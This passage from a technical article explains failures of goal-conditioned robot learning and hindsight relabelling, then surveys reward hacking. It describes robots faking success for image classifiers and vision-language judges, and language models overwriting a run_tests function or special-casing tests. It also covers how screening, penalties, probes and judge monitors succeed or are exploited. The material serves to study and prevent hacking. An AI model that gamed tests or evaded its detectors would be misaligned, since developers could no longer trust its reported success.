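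Brun and Sun see this caution as an advantage because the method avoids abrupt changes in behaviour and never produces an action that the initial policy would not have taken. This helps if the initial policy was good, but if the steering was poor, the final policy still can't take the actions that the steering left out.

### Several goals at once

A HuGE robot pursues many different targets during training, which breaks the guarantee of steady improvement. Eysenbach and colleagues split each round of relabelled imitation into two steps. The averaging step pools the actions that the robot took in a state, whichever goal it was pursuing:

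$$b(a \mid s) = \sum_g p(g \mid s)\, b(a \mid s,g),$$

where $p(g \mid s)$ is how often the robot was pursuing goal $g$ when it was in state $s$. The improvement step then multiplies this average by the chance that each action leads to the goal. Improvement always helps compared with the average, but the average may be worse than the policy that the robot already had for that goal.

Suppose a robot can use either of two strokes to hit a puck towards a left or right target. One stroke reaches the left target 60% of the time and the right target 40%, and the other does the reverse. The robot picks the better stroke for each target 90% of the time, so it succeeds in 58% of attempts. If both targets are equally common, averaging gives each stroke a 50% share. Improvement then raises the better stroke's share to only 60%, so the success rate falls from 58% to 52%. In a similar example by Eysenbach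 and colleagues, with two equally common tasks and a continuous range of actions, one round lowered the return by about 13%.

They use such cases to prove that, in some environments, relabelled imitation can miss the best policy, produce a policy worse than the one that gathered the data, or make the policy worse with every repetition. The proofs don't show how common these environments are. Averaging does no harm when the robot visits different states for different goals, and it can help when the goals call for similar actions.

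Steering can also affect the policy through the weights $p(g \mid s)$, because HuGE's goal selector determines how often the robot pursues each target. Eysenbach and colleagues tested uneven weights on a small map with two goals, one set nine times as often as the other. Imitation produced a nearly optimal policy for the common goal but not for the rare one. A shortage of data could not have caused the difference, because they calculated every update exactly.

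If the designers care about only one goal, they can remove the averaging step by pursuing that goal in every attempt. HuGE can't do this, because it works by sending the robot to intermediate states.

For several goals, Eysenbach and colleagues propose training a second network to imitate the same data without seeing the goals, which gives an estimate of the average $b(a \mid s)$. Dividing the imitation policy by this estimate leaves the chance of success, which then multiplies the robot's previous policy for the goal in question:

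$$\tilde\pi(a \mid s,g) \propto \frac{\pi(a \mid s,g)}{b(a \mid s)}\; b(a \mid s,g).$$

The correction removes habits that belong to other goals, but repeated rounds can then weaken those needed for the current goal. Their convergence proof also requires the program to discard any attempt whose probability under the policy for the substitute goal differs from its probability under the original policy by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$. The remaining shortfall is then at most $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. With a discount of 0.9 this is $180\varepsilon$, and since returns lie between 0 and 1, the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.006. They did not discard these attempts in their main experiments.

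On the benchmark tasks that Ghosh and colleagues used, the correction improved results by a median of only 3%, so the leftover habits did little damage there. It helped much more with lopsided data. The median improvement was 149% when the data came from a trained policy that deliberately took a wrong action 95% of the time, and 62% when the goals came from a narrow part of the usual range. Eysenbach and colleagues suspect that the standard tasks are easy for imitation because their data is close to uniform, and data that people have steered is unlikely to be that uniform.

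### Relabelling when luck matters

Relabelling can mislead a robot even when nobody has steered it badly. When chance affects outcomes, each relabelled example correctly records what happened but not what else could have happened.

*USHER* (Schramm, Deng and colleagues, 2022) describes this as survivorship bias in hindsight experience replay (HER), the value-learning method of Andrychowicz and colleagues. Suppose a shortcut has a 75% chance of stopping the robot for good. HER relabels each attempt with the place the robot reached, so successful attempts become examples of reaching the far side, and failed ones become examples of reaching the spot where the robot stopped. The relabelled examples for the far side therefore include no failures of the shortcut.

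HER reduces the error by keeping the original goal in some samples, often one in five. Out of 100 samples from attempts to cross by the shortcut, 20 keep the far side as their goal, and 5 of those succeed. If the other 80 take the attempt's final position as their goal, that position is the far side for 20 of them, and all 20 succeed. Among the 40 samples with the far side as their goal, the shortcut therefore seems to work in 25, or 62.5%, when its true success rate is 25%.

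An error of this size can change the robot's choice. In a grid test, Schramm and colleagues discounted rewards by a factor of 0.825 per step. At that rate, if a sure arrival by the shortcut is worth 1, a safe route four steps longer is worth 0.46. That is more than the shortcut's true value of 0.25 but less than its apparent value of 0.625. In the actual test, HER took a short, risky path, while plain Q-learning, which doesn't relabel, learned the correct values and took the longer route.

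In a driving simulation with a traffic light, HER learned to run the red light. In another test, the robot could jump to a random place but could not move again afterward, and HER learned to make the jump every time.

The distortion has an exact form. After relabelling with a substitute goal $g$, the probability of seeing next state $s'$ in the data is

$$P(s' \mid s,a,g) = \frac{P(g \mid s')}{P(g \mid s,a)}\; P(s' \mid s,a),$$

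where $P(g \mid s')$ is the chance that relabelling later picks $g$ as the goal. In the shortcut example, $g$ is certain once the robot has got through and has a 25% chance before that. The ratio is therefore 4, which turns a 25% chance of getting through into 100%.

Schramm and colleagues' correction, USHER, trains a network to predict these chances and weights each example to cancel the ratio. To keep the weights from growing without limit, it mixes in some goals drawn at random from the whole range. It also separates the goal the robot was pursuing from the goal used to calculate the reward, so it can estimate how well a policy aimed at one place will reach another.

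The corrected robot waited at the red light. In a simulated ball-throwing task with a 50% chance of wind, the robot hit its target 75% of the time with USHER and 55% with HER. On a real wheeled robot whose fast route was sometimes blocked, USHER succeeded in 6 of 10 blocked trials and HER in 4, which is too few trials to tell whether the methods differ. In simulation, USHER succeeded on this task nearly 100% of the time and HER about 50%. USHER matched HER on robot-arm tasks without chance events, but needed about two and a half times as many network evaluations per update. Its guarantee fails if the robot can't observe everything that affects the outcome.

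Relabelled imitation treats the shortcut differently because failed crossings add no examples of reaching the far side. A risky action therefore loses weight in proportion to its failures, but the policy still takes it in proportion to its past use and success, as with grip A.

Štrupl and colleagues proved that relabelled imitation reaches the best policy in deterministic environments and stays close to it when there is little enough randomness, provided that either the starting conditions are suitable or only one policy is optimal. A version that mixes some uniformly random actions into the policy doesn't need these conditions. In a more random environment, they found that a tiny change in the probabilities could make the success rate change abruptly. Their proofs assume a finite number of states and unlimited data. A robot arm that occasionally slips may be close enough to deterministic,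 but a car in traffic probably isn't.

### Learning from the goal the robot missed

Relabelling can also reinforce a bad habit, because it treats every failure as a success at reaching a different goal. In one experiment, agents began with a habit of moving right, so each failed attempt became a correct example of reaching a place on the right. The policy improved for those places, but the agent learned nothing about why it had missed the other places. Relabelled imitation did not overcome the habit, and neither did a version that gave more weight to better attempts.

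*Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* adds the missing negative feedback. When an attempt ends far from its original goal, the agent lowers its estimate of how likely those actions are to reach that goal. The method measures this distance with a network that learns which states tend to occur within a few steps of each other in the agent's own attempts. With this method, the agent recovered from the rightward habit and did almost as well as one that started without the habit.

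In a second test, all goals lay in one room of a four-room map for the first 20,000 training attempts, then moved to the opposite room. This change resembles steering that keeps a robot in the wrong part of a building and then stops. The agent with negative feedback recovered its earlier performance, while ordinary relabelled imitation remained the weakest method tested.

In a separate test, the agent learned slowly from negative feedback alone and got stuck with positive feedback alone, so the method needs both. All these results are averages over five runs in simple simulations. They show that an agent can unlearn a habit it started with, but nobody was steering it back towards that habit as it learned.

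### Random, systematic and malicious steering

Random mistakes, like those Torne and colleagues added to HuGE's feedback, waste time but keep coverage broad. If noise led the robot to try both grips equally often, it would use grip A 33% of the time after one round of imitation, compared with 82% when a shared preference had made grip A 90% of the data.

Systematic mistakes push the data in the same direction every round. They do little harm when the action they favour never reaches the goal, as may often be true in a kitchen where a door either opens or stays shut. The lasting damage comes when that action works some of the time.

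A malicious steerer can try to keep useful data out altogether. HuGE gives every visited state some chance of selection, but consistent lies can make that chance tiny for useful states. When 30% of annotators disagree with a wrong comparison of two states, the Bradley-Terry formula limits the gap between the states' scores to about 0.85. When all of them give the same wrong answer, no finite gap fits best, so the gap keeps growing throughout the goal selector's training. At a gap of 2, with the trust setting $\alpha$ at 5, the robot returns to the wrong state about 22,000 times for each return to the right one.

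Value learners are vulnerable too, because their networks generalize across similar cases. An attacker who cannot change what happens when the robot uses grip B on a given cabinet could still have it try B only on jammed cabinets. The network may then predict that B also fails on similar cabinets that aren't jammed.

Designers could leave some attempts unsteered. Suppose 10% of attempts choose between the grips at random and an attacker steers all the others to grip A. Grip B then makes up 5% of the data, or 50 tries in 1,000, which is plenty for a value learner to learn that it always works. Imitation would still choose A about 90% of the time. If the robot had no earlier preference between the grips, dividing each grip's weight by its share of the data, as Eysenbach and colleagues do, would reduce that figure to 33% in one round.

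## What can be exploited when no human score is maximised?

An agent that ignores human scores still has an objective. HuGE's robots learn to reach goals, and the usual reward for reaching a goal $g$ is

$$r_g(s) = 1 \text{ if } \lVert \phi(s) - \phi(g) \rVert \le \epsilon, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Here $\phi(s)$ is the program's representation of a state, such as a door's angle or a camera image, and $\epsilon$ is the largest difference that still counts as success. Designers choose the goal, $\phi$ and $\epsilon$. The result is a proxy reward, which stands in for what they want, an open cabinet.

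HuGE learns by imitation rather than from this reward, but its policy still learns to reach targets in the representation the designers chose. The targets were coordinates in most of the simulated tasks, while the real robots worked from 64-by-64-pixel images. Torne and colleagues had no automatic test of success for the drawing task, so two annotators scored the finished drawings from 0 to 10. The researchers needed these scores to tell whether the robot had learned to draw, but they never trained it on them.

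### A shut door that counts as open

Suppose the designers give the cabinet robot a goal photograph that they took just after opening the door, while the arm still covered most of the door. The robot can leave the door shut and hold its arm in a similar pose, and the image will differ from the photograph in only 80 of 4,096 pixels, or about 2%. If the test tolerates differences in 3% of the pixels, it will count the shut door as open.

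A stricter test may not help. If the arm opens the door but stops slightly higher than in the photograph, the image might differ from it by 5%, and any tolerance that accepts this success also accepts the shut door.

Rejecting real successes also harms training. In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019), a robot arm learned to reach positions from colour and depth images, with a reward based only on whether it had reached the goal. A simple version performed much worse towards the end of training because many of its negative rewards were wrong. Balancing and filtering the rewards brought the arm about as close to its goals as training on the true state did.

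How often the cabinet robot fakes success by blocking the view depends on how it learns. If blocking the view takes 5 steps and opening the door takes 20, a value learner with a discount of 0.95 per step values them at about 0.77 and 0.36, so it learns to block the view. This is reward hacking as Skalse and colleagues define it. An imitation learner keeps the mix of routes in its data, because both routes count as complete successes. If the door was shut in nine in ten of the attempts that matched the photograph, the robot will leave it shut about nine times in ten.

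Hindsight relabelling does not prevent the problem. Relabelled examples are always correct when they record the full state, but an image records only what was visible to the camera. An attempt that ends with the arm in front of a shut door shows how to produce that image, but not how to open the cabinet.

An angle sensor on the hinge would expose the fake. But if the goal is only a hinge angle, a robot that bends the hinge while forcing the door open also meets it.

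### Which failures does training reward?

The cabinet robot can fail in three ways even though it never maximises a human score.

| Cause | Example | What training does |
|---|---|---|
| The goal omits something that matters | The robot opens the door but bends the hinge | Gives full credit, and may favour the damage if forcing the door is quicker |
| The success test accepts a look-alike | The arm in front of a shut door matches the photograph | Gives full credit for a failure |
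| A state misleads the annotators | They judge the hidden door to be nearly open | Gives no credit if the target is an open door, but sends the robot to the hidden door more often |

Perfect annotators would prevent only the last of these failures, because HuGE's annotators decide neither the goal nor what counts as reaching it. The causes can also combine. If annotators favour the hidden door and the success test wrongly accepts it, their steering supplies more examples of behaviour the test should reject.

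### The incentive to please annotators

When a policy maximises a score $f$ learned from people, each training update has the form

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[f(\tau)\, \nabla \log \pi(\tau)\right],$$

where $\tau$ is a whole attempt and $\log \pi(\tau)$ is the sum of the log probabilities of its actions. Attempts with higher scores become more probable, whether the robot did the task or only looked as if it had. Misleading the annotators therefore pays as well as satisfying them.

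HuGE's imitation update does not use $f$. If every annotator changed their answers but the stored attempts stayed the same, the policy update would be identical. Training therefore gives the robot no incentive to please or mislead anyone.

There is still a feedback loop. The policy determines which states people compare, and their answers influence where the goal selector sends the robot next. Suppose the robot returns to the hidden door, moves at random and finds a pose in which the arm looks even more like an open door. Annotators will probably rate that pose higher, so the robot will return to it more often and explore from there. Over many rounds, the robot can collect increasingly convincing fakes even though the policy is never rewarded for deception. An agent's behaviour also influences which experiences it learns from, so people never fully control the data.

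This selection is weaker than maximising the score because it chooses only among states the robot has already visited, and the trust setting $\alpha$ limits how strongly it favours the highest-rated ones. The incentive to mislead returns if people's judgements also decide what counts as success, as they do when designers train a success test on human labels.

### Success tests that robots have fooled

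Designers often cannot write a program that recognises success in an image, so they train a classifier on examples and use its estimated probability of success as the reward. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) explains that a robot can exploit such a classifier by reaching states unlike those the classifier was trained on, where its estimates may be wrong.

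A recent case shows how hard this can be to notice. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. They took the reward from Robometer, a model that estimates the probability of success from eight video frames and the instruction. They then tested the trained policies on a real robot, with 120 trials for each row of the table.

| Training | Opened the middle drawer | Failed and opened the upper drawer instead |
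|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| On Robometer's score | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| On the simulator's record of task completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| On Robometer's score for corrected images | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Training on Robometer's score raised the success rate, but the share of attempts that opened the wrong drawer nearly tripled. A developer who watched only the success rate would have seen nothing wrong.

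Robometer also looked accurate before training. Given one successful attempt and one failed attempt by the untrained policy, it scored the success higher about 85% of the time. When the failed attempt involved opening the wrong drawer, this fell to 54%, little better than chance. The overall figure hid this weakness because most failures achieved almost nothing and were easy to recognise. The average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts. Training favours outcomes that score above the average, so it made both successes and wrong-drawer failures more common.

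Robometer's published training procedure also uses its estimate as a success test, ending an attempt when the estimate passes 0.6. In another set of drawer attempts, this test accepted 89% of the wrong-drawer failures and only 73% of the real successes. A goal-reaching robot that used the same test would have the same problem, even if no person scored its behaviour.

General-purpose models have made cruder mistakes. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) trained robots from scratch on 40 tasks, using a model's estimate of progress as the only reward. With estimates from GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, both released in 2025, the robots often earned high estimates while failing the task. Some learned to arrange the camera or the objects so that the model reported success. The models mistook a hidden object for a lifted one and a nearby gripper for a grasp, much like the people who watched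 the simulated robot hand. In a manual review of 100 attempts, falsely detecting success was the main error in 42% of GPT-5's failures and 38% of Gemini 3 Pro's.

*RoboReward* (2026) describes Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model designed for robotics, scoring robots' work both too high and too low. The model gave full marks to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it belonged, but only two out of five to one that had opened a drawer as instructed.

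### Repairing the test

One remedy is to keep training the classifier on the robot's own behaviour. *SERL* (2024) describes a method called VICE, which adds every state the robot visits to the classifier's training data as a failure. A fake success then loses its high score soon after the robot finds it. VICE also labels real successes as failures, so it depends on the designers' original examples of success to offset those labels. Singh and colleagues report that VICE usually needed around 50,000 such examples when working from images.

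They reduced this burden by asking a person about the images that the classifier rated most likely to be successes. This worked better than asking about the images it was least certain about, because a robot exploits false successes, which are found only among the high-scoring images. With 25 to 75 questions per training run, real robots learned to place books on a shelf, drape cloth and push mugs onto a coaster in one to four hours. But the person sees the same camera image as the classifier. If they mistake the hidden cabinet door for an open one, their answer adds a failure to the examples of success.

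Designers can also prepare the classifier for likely mistakes. In *PAKT* (2026), the training data for each task includes about 1,500 images of success and 3,000 of failure. Some failures are deliberately close to success, such as a partly inserted memory module. The classifier then stays fixed while the robot learns, so it cannot correct for new ways the robot finds to fake success.

Schroeder and colleagues trained their own reward model, SOLE-R1, on videos that included realistic failures. Robots trained with SOLE-R1 succeeded at least half the time on 24 of the 40 tasks, compared with seven tasks for robots trained with GPT-5. Robots hacked SOLE-R1 considerably more often when its training data left out the realistic failures. Imagined success accounted for only 9% of SOLE-R1's reviewed failures. More often, it gave too little reward for the robot to learn from, which is safer but still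 leaves the task undone.

Luo and colleagues propose checking the reward model before training begins. Developers run the untrained policy, label its attempts and compare the average score of wrong-object failures with that of the outcomes they could replace. In all nine of their studies, the check correctly predicted whether these failures would become more common. They made seven of the predictions before training. The check needs 120 to 512 labelled attempts, while one training run uses 5,040.

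They also found a fix for simulated training, which produced the last row of the drawer table. After each attempt, the program moves every object not named in the instruction back to its starting place, renders the images again and has Robometer score the new images, so opening the upper drawer earns nothing. This would not help with the hidden cabinet door, because the robot's own arm creates that illusion.

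### Relabelling the failures of language agents

Hindsight relabelling is easy when goals are lists of coordinates, but a language agent, which carries out tasks by browsing websites or calling other programs, receives its goal as a written request. To relabel a failed attempt, someone has to describe the task it did complete, and the description may be wrong.

*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) gives this job to two language models. After the program discards attempts with serious errors, one model summarises what the agent achieved and writes a request that the attempt would have satisfied. A second model, from a different developer, checks the request against the record of the attempt. Both must report enough confidence, and the first model has up to three tries. If no request passes both models, the program can still keep one that only the first model accepted, at a slightly lower level of confidence.

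Ding tested the method on web tasks that were not in the training data. The table gives results for a language model with 7 billion parameters. Human reviewers judged whether the labels were valid.

| Training | Success rate | Invalid labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2% | – |
| Successful attempts only | 17.8% | – |
| AgentHER with random requests | 20.4% | – |
| AgentHER without the confidence filter | 22.3% | 15.0% |
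| AgentHER with one model | 25.7% | 5.9% |
| AgentHER with two models | 26.5% | 2.9% |

Across four language models and two benchmarks, relabelling raised the success rate by 7.6 to 11.4 percentage points over training on successes alone. But even training with random requests did better than training on successes alone, so a higher success rate is poor evidence that the labels are right.

The measured error rates are low, but they come from small samples. For web tasks, three reviewers examined 137 labels that both models had accepted and found four (2.9%) invalid. When only one model checked the labels, about ten of 169 were invalid. The second model probably helped, but the samples are too small to tell by how much. On the other benchmark, which tests software tool use, 4.0% of the labels that both models accepted were invalid.

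One of Ding's examples of an accepted label looks wrong. The user had asked for a software project's open issues that nobody had updated in the last 30 days. The agent found 11 open issues, eight of them recent, but overlooked the other three and concluded that there were "8 open issues, all recent". The first model rewrote the request as one for all the user's open issues, with their labels and dates, and both models accepted the attempt as a success. Unless the printed summary omits part of the answer, training on this example teaches the agent to report eight issues when there are 11.

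In another example, the user wanted a Michelin-starred Italian restaurant that was open late on Sundays and had a vegan menu. The agent found a well-rated Italian restaurant with a vegan menu, and the new request omitted the Michelin star and the late Sunday opening. The new request may be an accurate label, but the agent gets no practice at meeting the conditions it missed.

Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Language Agents through BREW*, also have a language model rewrite the task after a failure, but they then run the agent again on the new task. About half of the failures become successes this way. The second run checks whether the agent can do the new task when asked, although a grader still has to judge whether it succeeded.

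### Relabelling a robot's attempts from video

A vision-language-action (VLA) model controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) relabel such models' failures during training.

The method builds on a common algorithm that compares several attempts at the same instruction, usually eight, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, the robot learns nothing from the group. The method takes a failed attempt from a group with a low success rate and gives a vision-language model the video and a list of the objects in the scene. The model writes an instruction that matches what the robot did, or answers "Nothing" if the robot touched no object. The same model then scores the video of every attempt in the group against the new instruction, giving 1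 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 if the outcome is unclear. The robot trains on these scores as well as on the reward for its original task.

In simulation, the method matched the final performance of ordinary training with about a fifth as many attempts. On a real robot that had to put a green container in a bowl, it raised the success rate from 0% to 56% in 160 attempts, compared with 22% for ordinary training. Each real-robot result comes from a single training run. With both methods, a human operator judged success on the original task, so the robot was still being trained to maximise a human score, and the relabelled attempts were additional training.

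Pairing instructions accurately with attempts mattered more here than in Ding's experiments. The robot eventually succeeded at closing a simulated microwave 94% of the time. When Xu and colleagues shuffled the new instructions between groups but left the attempts and scores unchanged, its success rate fell to 0%. Removing either the "Nothing" option or the "unsure" option also made learning less efficient.

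The paper reports no error rate for the labels and warns that the model may describe things that did not happen. In one example, the robot was told to put a wine bottle in a bowl, and the new label was to pour the bottle's contents into the bowl.

### Can the relabelling model be fooled?

A relabelling model acts as a judge, and an agent that keeps training on its verdicts can exploit it. In Ding's main experiment, an older model, GPT-3.5, produced all the failed attempts before relabelling began, so it could not adapt to the judges, and their mistakes acted as ordinary errors in the data. Ding also ran further rounds in which the newly trained agent supplied the failures. The agent's success rate rose from 26.5% to 28.2%, while the share of failures that the judges accepted fell from 71.5% to 66.0%. One would expect that share to rise if the agent were learning to satisfy the judges, but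 Ding gives no error rate for the later rounds.

The robot method is more exposed because the model's verdict is used as a reward. Suppose a gripper is in front of a mug and the model mislabels it as having lifted the mug. The model writes "pick up the mug" and gives the attempt the full reward, so training makes the robot more likely to hover when asked to pick up a mug. The second query may not catch the mistake, since the same model answers it from the same camera view. Ding's results suggest that a different model is a better check. Invalid labels fell from 5.9% to 4.4% when one model did both the labelling and the checking, and to 2.9% when two different models did.

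Xu and colleagues limit how much the relabelled attempts can affect each update, and they keep the original task's reward unchanged. Both measures reduce the damage from bad labels but do not correct the labels. Some evidence suggests that the labels were mostly sound. As the robot learned to close the microwave, it stopped reaching for a nearby mug when told to close the door, so it had learned to distinguish the two tasks.

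A rising success rate on the original task cannot show whether the robot is exploiting the relabelling model, because successes and wrong-drawer failures rose together in the drawer experiment. A better test would compare the model's labels throughout training with the simulator's record of what moved. If the share of false successes grew, the robot would be learning to exploit the model.

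## Does steering the data reduce hacking in language models?

HuGE's robots never train on a human score, but developers of language models usually still train the model to maximise a reward they know is flawed, such as a set of software tests that a program can pass by cheating. When they steer, they change only which answers the model generates or which answers stay in the training data. Cheating still earns a high reward, so steering has to keep the model from training on answers that cheat.

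### What happens to a flagged answer

In a common training method, the model writes 16 answers to the same problem and the algorithm compares them with one another. Answer $i$ gets the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive weights more probable and answers with negative weights less probable.

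Suppose an answer earns 0.5 points for correct formatting and another 3 for passing the tests. Of the 16 answers, three are correct, four pass the tests by cheating and nine are wrong. If developers have a detector for the cheats, they can screen out those four answers before the comparison or impose a penalty of 3 points on each.

| Method | Weight of a correct answer | Weight of a cheat | Weight of a wrong answer |
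|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | +1.13 | +1.13 | −0.88 |
| Screening | +1.73 | none | −0.58 |
| Penalty | +2.08 | −0.48 | −0.48 |

Screening gives the cheats no weight in the update, so training does not push the model away from them. It leaves every reward unchanged but lowers the average against which the algorithm compares the remaining answers. The penalty gives a cheat a reward no higher than a wrong answer's, so training discourages both.

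### A coding task with a loophole

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026) compares the two methods on a task where cheating emerges without encouragement. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, Alibaba's open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, on 992 programming problems of medium and high difficulty. The rewards were the same as in the example above. Each problem ended with a note that a function called run_tests would evaluate the model's solution. If the model wrote its own run_tests function, that function replaced the real one. The prompt did not mention this loophole.

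The researchers counted an answer as a hack if it passed its own version of the tests but failed the real ones. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. In every run, it found the loophole within about 80 to 100 training steps. After 200 steps, the model hacked in about 79% of its answers to new problems, and in another 14% it solved the problem but replaced the tests anyway. When the researchers closed the loophole and trained on the same problems, the hacking rate stayed at about zero.

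Some of the replacement tests were empty, some printed results without checking them, and others checked only the simple examples in the problem statement. For the final evaluation, the researchers gave the test function one of ten similar names, so memorising the original name could not explain the result. They also tried a prompt explaining that the function raises an error when a test fails, in case the model had misunderstood its purpose. The hacking rate was lower with this prompt, at about 21%, but they tested this prompt only once.

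### Why hacking crept back under perfect screening

The researchers then repeated the training with screening or penalties, using three runs for each condition. When an exact detector checked every answer against the real tests, penalties kept hacking at about 0% and screening kept it at 0.9%. Both methods also led to slightly better coding than training without the loophole, which the researchers had not expected and could not explain.

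A rate of 0.9% is low, but hacking was slowly rising in some screening runs, even though no hack had contributed to an update. The researchers' explanation is that screening removes hacks but not the behaviour that accompanies them. The detector did not flag answers that replaced the tests and also solved the problem, so these kept earning the full reward. The model came to replace tests more often, and when it did so on a problem it could not solve, the result was a hack.

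A made-up example shows how screening can encourage this habit. Suppose ten of 100 answers replace the tests, and the model solves 20% of problems whether it replaces them or not. Eight of the ten are hacks, and screening drops them. The other two are correct and earn 3.5 points each, while the 90 answers that leave the tests alone earn 1.1 on average. In the remaining data, replacing the tests seems to go with success. The same survivorship bias made relabelling robots treat a risky shortcut as safe. With a penalty instead, all ten answers stay in the data and earn 1.1 on average, so replacing the tests brings no advantage.

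### When the detector makes mistakes

Developers rarely have an exact detector, so the researchers simulated weaker ones by randomly flipping 10% or 30% of the exact detector's labels. They also built two realistic detectors: a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, and a judge, which is another language model that reads the answers.

Penalties prevented hacking more often than screening did. Across the five detectors, hacking ended above 20% in four of the 15 screening runs, including two of the three that used the judge, and in one of the 15 penalty runs. The judge was right only about half the time during training, but it caught roughly 85 to 95% of the hacks, and penalties based on it still gave some protection. With so few runs, chance could easily produce a gap of four to one, and single runs often gave misleading results.

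Screening harmed coding ability less than a penalty did. At equal detector accuracy, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more problems (confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). When the detector wrongly flags an honest answer, screening only discards that answer, while a penalty lowers the probability of everything in it, including sound code.

Screening and penalties also fail in different ways. In one screening run, the detector dropped more than half of all answers. The hacks it missed kept their full reward and made up a growing share of the remaining answers, until they dominated the updates. Penalties fail when they are too small. With a detector that is right 90% of the time, a hack earns 0.5 points when caught and 3.5 when missed, or 0.8 on average. An ordinary wrong answer earns at most 0.5, so a hack still earns more on average. Raising the penalty from 3 to 4 points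 would lower a hack's average to −0.1, but it would also take more points from answers wrongly flagged as hacks.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested this task again in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, with ten runs per condition and 400 training steps. Their results for penalties were less encouraging. With a probe trained on other kinds of data, or with a judge, most penalty runs still ended in hacking. Models sometimes learn to exploit a detector's flaws, so its accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it will work. Hacking also emerged in screening runs with the probe, and screening with the judge brought no benefit. Stronger penalties suppressed hacking more reliably, but in the harshest setting, in 40% of runs the model ended up giving only wrong answers.

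### Easier problems

Developers can also steer without a detector by choosing which problems the model trains on. Wong and colleagues mixed easier problems into the training data and left the reward and the loophole unchanged. The model initially solved 20% of the original problems and 49% of those in the easiest mixture. Without a detector, all ten runs on the original problems ended in hacking, as did six of ten on the easiest mixture. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on average with the easiest mixture. Extending these runs to 800 steps changed the results little, so the easier problems did more than postpone hacking.

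The formula for the weights suggests why. If a hack is the only one of 16 answers to a hard problem that passes, it gets a weight of 3.9. If eight honest answers also pass, its weight is only 0.9. A model's first few hacks therefore influence training much less when they occur on problems it can often solve.

Whether hacking earns more than an honest attempt also depends on a problem's difficulty when the detector is imperfect. If a detector with 90% accuracy also flags 10% of honest attempts, an honest attempt at a problem that the model solves with probability $p$ earns $0.2 + 3p$ on average. A hack earns 0.8, which is more whenever $p$ is below 20%. By the time hacking usually broke out, the model solved about 35% of the problems, so an honest attempt earned about 1.25 on average, but hacking still earned more on the hardest problems.

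In a second task, Wong and colleagues combined easier problems with screening. A model answered medical questions in which the patient suggested a diagnosis, and it earned half the full reward for agreeing with a patient who was wrong. Penalties based on a probe had not reduced this sycophancy. Screening with a more sensitive probe and using easier questions reduced it by 22 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the flawed reward, and lowered accuracy by about one point. The same method reduced hacking by only 9 points in a model that wrote biographies and earned reward for inventing facts, and the screening and easier examples slightly worsened that result.

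### Removing cheats before reinforcement learning

Developers often fine-tune a model on a stronger model's answers before reinforcement learning begins, which gives them an earlier chance to screen those answers. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Countdown-Code* with an arithmetic puzzle. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and it could edit both its solution file and the test file.

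OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 example answers, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the tests. About 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. Only two of eight models learned to hack when reinforcement learning came first. Several of the others learned to hack after fine-tuning on the 15,599 answers, and one of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ended up hacking in 96% of its answers.

The researchers then removed the cheats from the examples and repeated the same reinforcement learning with that model. Hacking stayed near zero, even though the loophole was still open and using it still earned the full reward, because the model had never picked up the habit. The model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than with any other remedy they tried.

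Penalties during reinforcement learning also brought hacking below 20%, and the model still improved at the real task. Instructions that forbade editing the tests cut hacking faster, but the stricter version reduced the share of solved puzzles to zero. Filtering required a single exact check of each answer in a fixed set of examples, while the penalty required a detector throughout training.

Models sometimes hack the reward even when they have seen no examples of cheating. Two of the eight models found the loophole this way, and so did Qwen3-4B in the coding task.

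### Honest answers that taught cheating

Removing every cheat from the data can even leave a model more inclined to cheat, if the prompt that produced the data encouraged cheating. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with several tests, one of which was wrong. A solution could pass the wrong test only by treating that test's input as a special case. When told to pass the tests even if this required special cases, the model cheated in 28% of its answers.

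They then built a training set of only honest solutions. They drew ten answers to each problem, selected honest ones, used a language model to filter out remaining cheats and inspected the results by hand. This left 146 examples. Before training on them, they deleted the instruction to cheat, so the examples looked like answers to an ordinary request.

After this training, the model cheated more than before on new problems of the same kind. When the model was trained on honest answers but with the instruction left in place, cheating fell.

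The answers included the model's reasoning, which the filter had not examined. Half of the examples mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them and 20% identified the incorrect test. One task was to find the smallest of three numbers, and a test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. In its reasoning, the model identified the error and considered a workaround, but it then wrote a correct function. The filter accepted the function, but training also reinforced the reasoning about a workaround, now without any instruction that had prompted it, so imitation again preserved a habit of the policy that gathered the data.

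Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner also trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers. Cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often to begin with. In every model, deleting the instruction led to more cheating than keeping it, so the effect does not depend entirely on a hidden pattern that only GPT-4o-mini could pick up from its own writing. They did not train on the code without the reasoning, which would be the most direct test of their explanation. They observed the effect only in this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it.

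### Recontextualization

If changing the prompt between generation and training can teach a model to cheat, the reverse change might teach it not to. Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025), in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, developed this into a training method with three steps:

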